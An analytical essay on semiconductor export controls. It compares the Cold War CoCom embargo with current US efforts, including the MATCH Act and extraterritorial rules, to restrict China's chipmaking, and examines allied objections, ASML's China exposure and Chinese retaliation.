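The estimates may measure different things, such as the best chip Soviet engineers could make and the ordinary output of their factories. Some of the estimators also had a stake in the answer. Mountain was judging a policy he had run, and a shrinking lead suited the case made by Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985) reports that Weinberger presented the 1985 findings as proof that the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union".

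Assessments of CoCom's contribution are cautious. Philip Hanson, who wrote a 1981 study of Soviet technology imports that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. The CIA's 1986 report described controls as only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap and attributed more of it to Soviet management. James Noren, a CIA economist, later recalled that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about controls, because the United States often failed to get its allies to cooperate and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence in CoCom's favour may be how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against the controls.

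Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) are more negative in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, reporting that even studies designed to isolate the effect of American controls found no substantial evidence that it was significant. The data were poor, so this is only weak evidence that the effect was small. Levin and colleagues and Lind and Mastanduno all give more weight to the explanation that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained.

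### Why Soviet industry gained so little

A Soviet factory manager had to meet an output quota. Installing a new machine interrupted production and could make the factory miss it, while a manager who kept the old machine lost nothing, because no competitor would take the customers. If the new machine needed an unusual part, the manager could not simply order it from a firm in another industry, because there were few direct links between Soviet industries. Hanson found that Soviet enterprises had no equivalent of the large rewards that led Western firms to take risks on new technology.

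Much of the technology therefore went to waste. Merton recounts that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Soviet agencies also competed for imports. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. A smuggled computer was also of little use without skilled people to run it. Levin and colleagues note that a modern computing centre in 1985 needed engineers, data analysts and experienced managers.

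Soviet engineers often copied Western designs instead of developing their own. They reproduced Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. But copying took years, and by the time a Soviet plant could make a chip, Western firms had moved on to better ones. The US Department of Defense expected this problem to get worse, because copying a more complex chip meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering more difficult production steps.

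Weapons makers did much better than the rest of Soviet industry. They had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers. By the department's count, more than 5,000 of their research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of work. The officials had some reason to exaggerate, but their estimate suggests stolen technology was valuable to weapons designers. CoCom existed mainly to limit Soviet military power, so its leaks helped the industry it most needed to hold back.

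The department's finding that the microelectronics lead had halved complicates the claim that Soviet planning held back the country's technology as CoCom was meant to. Lind and Mastanduno use the finding as evidence that the embargo leaked, but they also argue that the Soviet Union could not absorb what it acquired. If Soviet factories had been unable to use Western chipmaking equipment, the equipment could not have closed half the gap.

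The department's own account suggests a way to reconcile the two. The department judged that the Soviet Union had enough technology to maintain adequate weapons but still depended on the West for innovation. Soviet engineers could run Western equipment and copy Western chips well enough to catch up with older designs, but they rarely developed the next design themselves. On this reading, central planning and the embargo reinforced each other, because planning kept the Soviet Union dependent on foreign machines while the embargo delayed those machines and made them more expensive.

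Chinese firms are much better than Soviet ones at learning from foreign technology and improving on it, and Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls will hold them back less. That is true of equipment that gets through, because a firm that can learn from a smuggled machine gains more from it. But such a firm also loses more when the machine never arrives. Levin and colleagues argue that restricting technology will not change the rate of innovation in a system that is badly organised to exploit it. By the same reasoning, restriction could matter more in a system that exploits it well. The Soviet failure to absorb technology is therefore a poor guide to how controls will affect China. Their effect will depend heavily on how much equipment they stop.

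### What a leaky regime can do

Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favourably, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they don't say how they measured this. They accept most of the failures that Lind and Mastanduno describe, and advise modest expectations of the present controls because CoCom struggled even in nearly ideal conditions. They differ from Lind and Mastanduno mainly on the remedy. Galeev and Sastry credit CoCom's success to cooperation among its members, so they want stronger joint institutions. They also want better tracking of goods after sale, because CoCom often lost sight of equipment once it left the factory.

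People who want a new CoCom can also answer that an embargo can work without stopping every import. The 1976 Defense Department task force wanted to preserve the American lead in key technologies, not to stop Soviet progress altogether. If an embargo delays a rival's access to each new generation of machines by three years, the rival eventually gets every machine. But it stays three years behind as long as the machines keep improving and it cannot make comparable ones itself.

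Lind and Mastanduno largely accept this. When the Texas National Security Review's podcast hosts asked whether the controls were worth the effort, Mastanduno said yes, provided the list stays short and concentrates on the most important items. He expects the controls to help modestly in keeping the United States ahead in the military use of technology. Lind said the controls had bought some time, but its value depended on what the United States did with it. She called for simpler regulation and more investment in research and skilled workers. To judge whether the controls are still working, she would look at how far Chinese chipmakers are from the most advanced processes and whether they can produce good chips in large numbers. She would take growing complaints and requests for waivers from allies as a sign that the effort was nearing its end.

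### Why they oppose a formal regime

Lind and Mastanduno specifically advise Washington against the 2022 design for a new regime. Most advanced economies have close ties to the United States but also depend heavily on trade with China, so their governments have good reason to avoid taking sides. Joining a formal regime aimed at China would force them to choose, or at least appear to. South Korea, for example, might refuse to join, and the United States would then feel obliged to penalise South Korean firms, bringing it into conflict with an ally.

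Lind and Mastanduno also expect that Washington would be tempted to use a formal regime's controls for wider foreign policy goals. The 2022 design would openly serve such goals, since its mandate covers human rights abuses and weak points in supply chains. They think agreement becomes harder to maintain the further controls stray from goods with a direct and significant military use.

The objection that a successor would force countries to take sides applies most strongly to a public body with a charter, which CoCom never was. Many of its members hesitated to take sides even in 1949, so they kept the arrangement informal and secret. A few supplier governments could do the same today, and the 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan was a step in that direction. Lind and Mastanduno also acknowledge that working without an institution has a drawback. CoCom's decisions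 applied to all its members at once, whereas separate negotiations have given Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment.

Their worry about wider foreign policy is a less persuasive reason to avoid a committee. By their own account, CoCom's other members refused to let Washington turn it into a political tool. The United States has no such committee now, and in 2025 it used its chip controls as leverage in trade talks with China without needing any ally's consent.

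Lind and Mastanduno want Washington to keep the controls narrow and continue working with the other supplier countries without a formal regime. They also want it not to use extraterritorial rules to punish allied firms or governments whose enforcement falls short. They doubt it will show such restraint, because the Biden administration had already threatened to use those rules against ASML and Tokyo Electron.

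## The case for using American jurisdiction instead of a committee

Supporters of American jurisdiction would rely mainly on the threat against ASML and Tokyo Electron that troubles Lind and Mastanduno. They point out that a handful of firms control the hardest steps in making an advanced chip, and that all of these firms use American technology. Washington can therefore write a rule without the unanimous consent that CoCom needed, and foreign firms must obey it or lose their American supplies.

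Most supporters of this approach would still hold talks with allies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* that controls are only as strong as the weakest link. It wants allies to match American controls, and the bill it supports would impose those controls on allies that refuse.

### Who holds the chokepoints

Five steps in the chip supply chain stand out for how few firms can perform them.

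| Step | Main firms | Home countries | What they need from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Siemens EDA has a German owner | American firms and engineers write most of it |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Light source from ASML's Californian subsidiary, Cymer |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | Many light sources also come from Cymer |
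| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Machines from the same three American firms |

Design software is the only one of the five steps that American firms mainly control. In the other four, the US government's influence comes largely from what allied firms buy from American ones. TSMC's factories use many American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and its customers design their chips with American software.

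China is closer, however, to replacing some of the machines that American firms sell than the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML sells. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though Chinese firms might struggle to make enough of them. In the spring of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* found no Chinese equivalent of immersion DUV lithography machines for volume production. American controls therefore depend heavily on ASML.

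The supply of goods that CoCom controlled was seldom so concentrated. Firms in several countries made most of the goods on the industrial list, so a Soviet buyer refused in one country could try another. If Washington had stopped Toshiba Machine from selling its milling machines, for example, Soviet shipyards could have turned to sellers in several West European countries. A machine tool of that period also contained far fewer chips and much less software than a lithography machine does now, which gave the United States less basis for claiming jurisdiction over its sale.

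### How American law reaches a foreign machine

American export rules cover goods made in the United States wherever they later go. The de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule extend them to goods made elsewhere.

Under the de minimis rule, a whole product comes under American rules if its share of American content is above a set threshold. To calculate the share, the exporter adds up the value of the American parts and software that would need a licence if sent to the same destination on their own, then divides the total by the product's price. The threshold is 25 per cent for most countries, including China, and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones such as Iran and North Korea. For some goods BIS has set it at zero.

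The foreign direct product rule depends on how a firm made the product, so it can apply to a product with no American parts at all. An exporter has to work through three questions:

1. Did the product come directly from American technology or software of a listed kind, or from a factory whose essential equipment did?
2. Is it a listed type of product, or is it going to a listed country or company? The exact combination varies between versions of the rule.
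3. If the rule applies, is there an exemption? If not, the exporter needs a licence from BIS.

BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's most advanced chips in Taiwan with American equipment, so BIS could require a licence for each sale. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped deliveries in September. This is the best precedent for relying on American jurisdiction, since Washington did not need a vote from any allied government. TSMC complied because defying the rule would have hurt it far more than losing Huawei as a customer. Firms that break the rule risk fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk.

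In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. Listed equipment now falls under American rules if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American technology. BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for listed equipment that contains an American chip. Nearly all modern equipment contains chips, and nearly all chip factories use American machines. But BIS exempted equipment from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

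Suppose a Dutch firm wants to sell a Chinese factory a lithography machine for €50 million. The machine contains €5 million of controlled American parts, or 10 per cent of its price.

- With a 25 per cent threshold, the machine stays outside American rules, because 10 is less than 25. The Dutch government alone decides whether it can go.
- With a zero threshold, the same 10 per cent brings the whole machine under American rules. A single controlled part worth €500 would have the same effect.
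- Under the December 2024 rule, the share makes no difference. If the machine is of a listed type, one chip made with American equipment is enough, even if the Dutch firm has replaced all €5 million of American parts. But the exemption applies because the machine comes from the Netherlands, so the firm needs no American licence. A similar machine from a country without the exemption, such as Singapore, would need one.

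The United States already claims authority under its own law over most of the equipment that it wants Dutch and Japanese firms to withhold, but BIS has chosen not to use that authority against countries with their own controls.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would take much of that choice away. Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten cosponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Under the bill, American officials would identify chipmaking equipment that China cannot yet produce in high volume and to a comparable standard, and list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would then ask supplier countries to stop selling the equipment to almost anywhere in China, and to stop supplying the listed factories with anything subject to American law. The bill exempts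 existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

The original bill gave allies 150 days to comply, with one possible extension of 90 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in committee later that month, allowed 240 days and an extension of 60. Press reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days, and Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, attributes that figure and the 90-day extension to the Senate version. The final number could matter a good deal to a government that has to change its regulations and to Chinese firms that want to stockpile. Both House texts require officials who extend the deadline to explain how they have tried to prevent stockpiling.

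If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. The bill combines all the tests in the example above. It covers equipment that is a direct product of American technology, equipment with any controlled American content, and equipment containing chips that were presumably made with American technology. The committee version also lets officials restrict what foreign manufacturers do with essential American components. For example, they could allow an American light source to go to ASML only if ASML did not put it in a machine for China. They could also end allied countries' current exemptions.

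A government could escape the MATCH Act's controls by adopting equivalent ones. Washington could then lift its restrictions on goods from that country, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules. The 2022 design for a new regime included a similar bargain, but under the MATCH Act American officials alone would decide which controls are equivalent.

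The bill would also change which Chinese buyers the controls cover. Existing rules focus mainly on individual factories, so a company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to one that makes advanced chips. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers hope to prevent this by applying the controls to whole companies. The bill's original text covers Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and their affiliates. Tom's Hardware points out that a subsidiary founded next year would be covered without a separate decision by BIS.

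ChinaTalk calls the resulting controls almost immutable because a future president could not relax them alone. But both House texts would expire after five years. They also give a lot of discretion to the officials who would write the regulations, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce only the bare minimum on spare parts.

### Servicing and the December compromise

Restricting servicing could have a faster effect than restricting sales, because China already has so many machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate there and that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It also reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the affected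 tools could be inoperable within a year.

The factories may well keep running. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and many work for Chinese subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, ChinaTalk expects Chinese factories to hire the same engineers at higher pay. The United States can order ASML to stop helping a factory, but it has much less power over a Chinese engineer who changes employer. Parts would be harder to replace than people. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and most replacements come from Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply some of these, and unauthorised suppliers already make copies of many other parts.

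The original bill effectively banned all servicing at the listed factories by requiring a licence and telling officials to refuse it. The committee version kept the licence requirement but dropped the automatic refusal from the controls that Washington would impose on an unwilling ally. By early December, the version for the defence bill had also dropped the ban. Eastland reports that companies will need American permission to service restricted tools but will not face an outright prohibition, and calls this a small win for equipment makers. If BIS refuses nearly all applications, however, the effect will be close to that of a ban.

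The act is not yet law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported plans to fold it into the Senate's defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve it, did so on 3 December. According to Eastland, congressional leaders have agreed to include the act with few changes, but they had not released the final text as of 4 December. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The Dutch government expects a vote in mid-December, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026).

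### European objections and the replies to them

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country is responsible for its own security policy and therefore its own export controls, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". According to IO+, the Dutch government prefers to judge sales case by case.

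The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said that if Congress adopts the MATCH Act, his government will ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). This hope has some basis, since the same administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework. But the framework was a regulation that BIS could rescind, while the MATCH Act would be a statute, and its sponsors wrote it partly to limit the administration's discretion.

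Germany also objects, because German firms supply ASML with optics and with lasers for its EUV machines, and they would lose business too. The Dutch government wants the European Union to treat the bill as a common problem. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma planned to raise it with EU trade ministers, and that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Metro reports that Sjoerdsma has also urged the EU to work out quickly how it could shield itself from the law.

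Supporters of the act accept that it will cause diplomatic friction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls that friction "real but justified" and argues that alliances that have already absorbed major shocks can survive another (CNAS 2026). But those shocks could equally have left allies less willing to tolerate a new one, and the Dutch campaign against the bill is some evidence that they did.

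Sponsors also defend the bill as fair to American toolmakers, who already face stricter rules on servicing than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor, promises a "level playing field" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. European politicians answer that Washington is treating European firms unfairly, because it wants to stop them from selling machines to China while it lets Nvidia sell AI chips there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

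Congress may weaken that complaint. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders have cleared for the same defence bill, would bar the sale to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The act would not by itself remove the double standard, because the H200 belongs to the previous generation. According to Eastland, Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, but that was not a legal ban.

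The two sides also disagree about whether further controls would help China's own toolmakers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that they would make Chinese firms develop competing machines faster. ASML has a large stake in the question, since Dassen estimates, according to IO+, that a full ban on servicing would cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. CNAS replies that the present controls already help China, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign machines they buy and from the people who service them. Both effects are plausible, since a ban would reduce that learning but give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy from domestic toolmakers and so finance their research. Neither Dassen nor CNAS has shown which effect is larger.

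### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried to impose its export controls on allied firms before. In the early 1980s West European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American firms from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for orders they had already accepted.

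The legal claim resembled the modern foreign direct product rule, and it relied on something close to a chokepoint. The pipeline's pumping stations needed gas turbines built around a rotor that General Electric had designed. British, West German and Italian firms assembled the turbines, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique was the only one outside the United States with a licence to make the rotors.

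Allied governments refused to give way. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms to comply with the American order. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, to deliver compressors it had built for the pipeline. West Germany and Italy told their firms to honour their contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, opposed him. The Commerce Department cut several of the firms off from American oil and gas equipment, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. In return, the allies agreed to study tighter controls on trade with the Soviet Union. Soviet gas began to reach France through the new pipeline in 1984.

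Europeans in 1982 also complained of a double standard. Reagan had ended the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, so American farmers could sell to the Soviet government while European engineers could not. Sjoerdsma makes much the same complaint about Nvidia's chips.

The episode shows that allied governments can order their firms to defy Washington, and that an American president may back down when they do. It is weaker evidence that ASML could defy Washington today. Alsthom already knew how to make General Electric's rotors, and General Electric had delivered others before the ban, so the European firms could finish much of the work without further American help. ASML, by contrast, needs a steady supply of American components to build and repair its machines. TSMC and ASML's other large customers also depend on American suppliers and could not easily protect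 ASML from American penalties.

When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. A similar EU ban on complying with the MATCH Act might therefore leave ASML facing conflicting European and American laws, with no practical way to ignore the American one. If the Dutch government wants to resist, its best chance may be to persuade the president to compromise, as its predecessors did in 1982.

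### Designing out American parts

A foreign company can also try to escape American jurisdiction by removing American technology from its products. European satellite makers did this after the United States put commercial satellites and their components under its weapons export rules in 1999, and American suppliers lost orders. The company now called Thales Alenia Space built satellites that it marketed as free of the controlled components, and sold some to Chinese operators, who launched them on Chinese rockets.

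The difficulty of replacing American parts in chipmaking equipment depends on which rule the maker wants to escape. Under a 25 per cent threshold, a firm whose machine has 30 per cent controlled American content would have to replace parts worth a little over 5 per cent of the price, assuming the price stayed the same. Under a zero threshold, it would have to replace all the controlled American parts. That would be difficult but perhaps not impossible for a DUV machine, since Gigaphoton makes light sources in Japan. For EUV machines, no company makes a comparable alternative to the American-made light source.

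The rule on chips inside equipment is much harder to avoid. A manufacturer would need control electronics from a factory with no American equipment, and chips designed without American software. Few such factories exist, and Chinese firms, which have the most to gain from them, are working hardest to build them. The American rules are therefore probably safe from this kind of evasion for some years, but they give foreign suppliers a lasting reason to look for alternatives.

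The incentive to remove American parts is strongest when American law forbids a sale that the seller's own government would allow. A Dutch firm gains nothing by removing them if Dutch law would stop the sale anyway, and it gained little while BIS exempted Dutch equipment. If the Netherlands refused to match the American controls and Washington imposed them under the MATCH Act, ASML would have a reason to buy its light sources in Japan, and its competitors to advertise machines outside American jurisdiction.

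## China's place in world trade and its power to retaliate

Allied firms lose Chinese customers whether Washington imposes export controls through a committee of allies or through its own jurisdiction. Critics of the CoCom comparison cite this loss more often than any other difference. The Soviet Union was largely outside the Western economy, while China is among the largest buyers and sellers in it. An allied government that joins the controls therefore gives up sales and risks retaliation from a country whose exports its industries need.

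### Trade with the Soviet bloc and trade with China

The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. Lind and Mastanduno point out in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

A country's largest trading partner may still account for a modest share of its trade. According to national statistics for 2024, China accounted for about a fifth of goods trade in each of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (about a quarter in Taiwan if Hong Kong is included), and under a tenth in Germany and the Netherlands. By this measure, the East Asian suppliers depend on China at least twice as much as CoCom's members depended on the Soviet bloc, while the two European suppliers' dependence is within the range for CoCom's members.

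Yet the Dutch government has campaigned harder than most against further American controls, so a country's total trade with China is a poor guide to how much it will resist. The same was true in the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why CoCom's members quarrelled over so little trade: Europe relied on some Soviet imports, certain firms sold a great deal to the Soviet Union, and European governments hoped that trade would improve relations. The gas pipeline that divided the allies in 1982 involved all three. Trade that is small for a country can be vital to one company or industry, which will then lobby its government.

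### What China is worth to ASML

ASML is the clearest present example. The table shows its sales to customers in China, in billions of euros.

| Year | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.6 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 10.2 | 36% |
| 2025 | 32.7 | 9.5 | 29% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 44–45 | 8.8–9.0 | about 20% |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from ASML's accounts (ASML, 2025). The last row is ASML's forecast of total sales multiplied by the 20 per cent share it expects from China. Both numbers appear in International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

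Press reports often give China's share of ASML's 2025 sales as 33 per cent. TrendForce, a market research firm, takes that number from ASML's results presentation, where it covers only machine sales. Total sales also include servicing and upgrades, of which China buys relatively little, so its share of the total was 29 per cent. The two percentages imply that Chinese customers spent about €8.1 billion on machines in 2025 and €1.4 billion on servicing and upgrades.

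China's falling share of ASML's sales makes the decline in its orders look larger than it is. In late 2025 ASML warned that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). The current forecast implies a fall of only 5 to 8 per cent. China's share is dropping mainly because chipmakers elsewhere are buying much more equipment to meet demand for AI. In July 2026 Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said that the company still expected 20 per cent of its sales to come from China, but that this was now a larger sum because it had raised its forecast of total sales (TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026)). Under the January forecast, 20 per cent would have been €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion.

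ASML could therefore lose at most about €9 billion a year in Chinese sales at the present level. Dassen estimated that a full ban on servicing would cost 14 to 15 per cent of revenue, or between €6.2 billion and €6.8 billion based on this year's sales. That is more than four times what Chinese customers spent on servicing and upgrades in 2025, so the estimate presumably includes machines they would no longer buy.

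Sales to China also help to pay for ASML's research. ASML's *Financial performance* gives a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 52.8 per cent for 2025. If sales to China earned the average margin, they produced about €5.0 billion in gross profit, slightly more than the €4.7 billion that ASML spent on research and development. A government that wants ASML to stay ahead of Chinese toolmakers has some reason to worry about cutting off that money.

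ASML could replace some of the sales it would lose in China. The company expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, so other customers would probably take some of the capacity that Chinese orders now use. They might not want the same machines, though. In 2025 Chinese firms bought more DUV machines than ASML had expected, while demand from makers of older kinds of chips elsewhere stayed weak.

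South Korean chipmakers are exposed in a different way because they own factories in China as well as selling there. Lind and Mastanduno quote SK Hynix's chairman on giving up the Chinese market: "We won't be able to recover." The Biden administration gave Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC waivers to send some embargoed technology to their Chinese plants. Lind and Mastanduno see this as putting the coalition's unity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

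### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Around the time CoCom was founded, the Soviet Union tried to retaliate by cutting its exports of manganese and chromium ore to the United States, but American steelmakers turned to other suppliers. China supplies a wider range of materials and has more control over the supply of many of them. It can also penalise particular companies or refuse to approve their mergers. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the main argument in Germany against a tougher line on China is the high risk of retaliation.

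China's export controls also work through licences, which officials can approve, delay or refuse. In the summer of 2023, soon after the Dutch government announced its licence requirement for chipmaking equipment, China imposed one on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. In December 2024, after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for the American rules, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

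The ban applied only to shipments to the United States, which let China punish the country leading the controls without hurting its other customers. But China can also use the same materials to pressure American allies. It has threatened to cut off South Korea's access to Chinese rare earths if South Korea sells equipment that relies on them to American military contractors.

Rare earths are metals whose uses include very strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In 2024, China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths but refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

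In October 2025 China announced much broader rules that borrowed three American methods. Like the de minimis rule, they covered foreign goods because of what the goods contain. The threshold was 0.1 per cent of a product's value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), compared with 25 per cent under the usual American rule. Like the foreign direct product rule, they covered some goods made abroad with Chinese technology. They also extended restrictions on listed organisations to those organisations' affiliates, much as BIS's Affiliates Rule had done less than two weeks before. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes the two affiliate rules as similar in effect.

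A lithography machine priced at €50 million would reach the 0.1 per cent threshold if it contained Chinese rare earths worth €50,000. A Dutch firm selling it could then need permission from the Dutch, US and Chinese governments, even if the customer were in Taiwan or Germany. CoCom's members never faced a target country that could claim authority over trade among the members themselves.

ASML began preparing for such restrictions in early 2024, focusing on the magnets in its machines. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports no material effect on customers so far. This is encouraging, but China suspended the October rules before they had been in force for long, so ASML's preparations have not been fully tested.

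### The Nexperia dispute

China can also do a lot of damage by withholding ordinary products. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government briefly took control of the company, and China stopped exports of its chips. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends most of them to a plant in China, which cuts them up and packages the chips. European carmakers could therefore run short of a part made largely in Europe.

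China agreed to let exports resume in late October, after talks between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Although the dispute began with a Dutch decision about a Dutch company, its worst effects eased as part of a bargain between Washington and Beijing. An ally that expects China to retaliate has to consider whether the United States will protect its interests in such a bargain or trade them away.

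The Nexperia dispute was linked to American export controls, though it did not start over chipmaking equipment and Free Malaysia Today calls it unrelated to ASML. BIS had already blacklisted Nexperia's parent company, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia itself. Relations between the Netherlands and China cooled sharply afterwards. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to visit China in the spring of 2027, and ASML's business there is likely to be a main topic (Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026)).

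### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

China's regulations of April 2026 let it forbid firms operating there to obey foreign extraterritorial rules. Britain used a similar law in the pipeline dispute, and the European Union used one over American sanctions on Iran.

If BIS ordered ASML to stop supplying a Chinese factory and the Chinese government forbade it to obey, ASML would have to break one country's law. It would probably choose by comparing the penalties. China could probably seize very little, since ASML's accounts list €89 million of buildings, equipment and other long-term assets there at the end of 2025, compared with €5.4 billion in the United States. Losing American components would also stop ASML from making machines for anyone.

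China could hurt ASML most by withholding materials or by shutting it out of whatever Chinese business American law still allowed. The threat of lost business is strongest when American controls are partial, because a near-total ban on sales to China would leave ASML with little business there to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix would still have much to lose, because they have large factories in China that they cannot move.

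### The truce and its extension

After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, American and Chinese export rules became part of a trade deal that also covered tariffs, port fees and soybeans. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October rules on rare earths, battery materials and related equipment until 10 November 2026. China also suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It promised to end its antitrust and anti-dumping investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, according to Mondaq's *United States And China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025).

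The suspensions did not end in November 2026 as planned:

- The Affiliates Rule is due to stay suspended until 10 January 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 24 September that the two governments had extended the truce to that date. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) noted that BIS had yet to publish its formal notice.
- China's October 2025 rules are suspended until the same day. Its commerce ministry announced the two-month extension on 9 November, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.
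- The ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027. The ministry announced this on 24 November, three days before the previous suspension was due to run out.

China has kept much of its export-control system in place. Exporters of gallium, germanium and antimony still need licences, and China still forbids sales to American military users or for military purposes. Jones Day does not list the April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths among the suspended measures. Chinese officials can therefore still slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

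Neither government seems confident that the truce will last. In early November Bessent urged China to implement its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". The National quotes a former senior American official as saying that some in the administration thought China had promised more than it had delivered. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including a 20 per cent rate for China. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that it reserved the right to protect its interests. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

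The truce is good evidence that retaliation can work. The Affiliates Rule was meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries, and the United States suspended it in return for minerals. But China didn't get everything it wanted. Trump said after the Busan meeting that the United States would still not sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the broad controls BIS introduced in 2022 remained.

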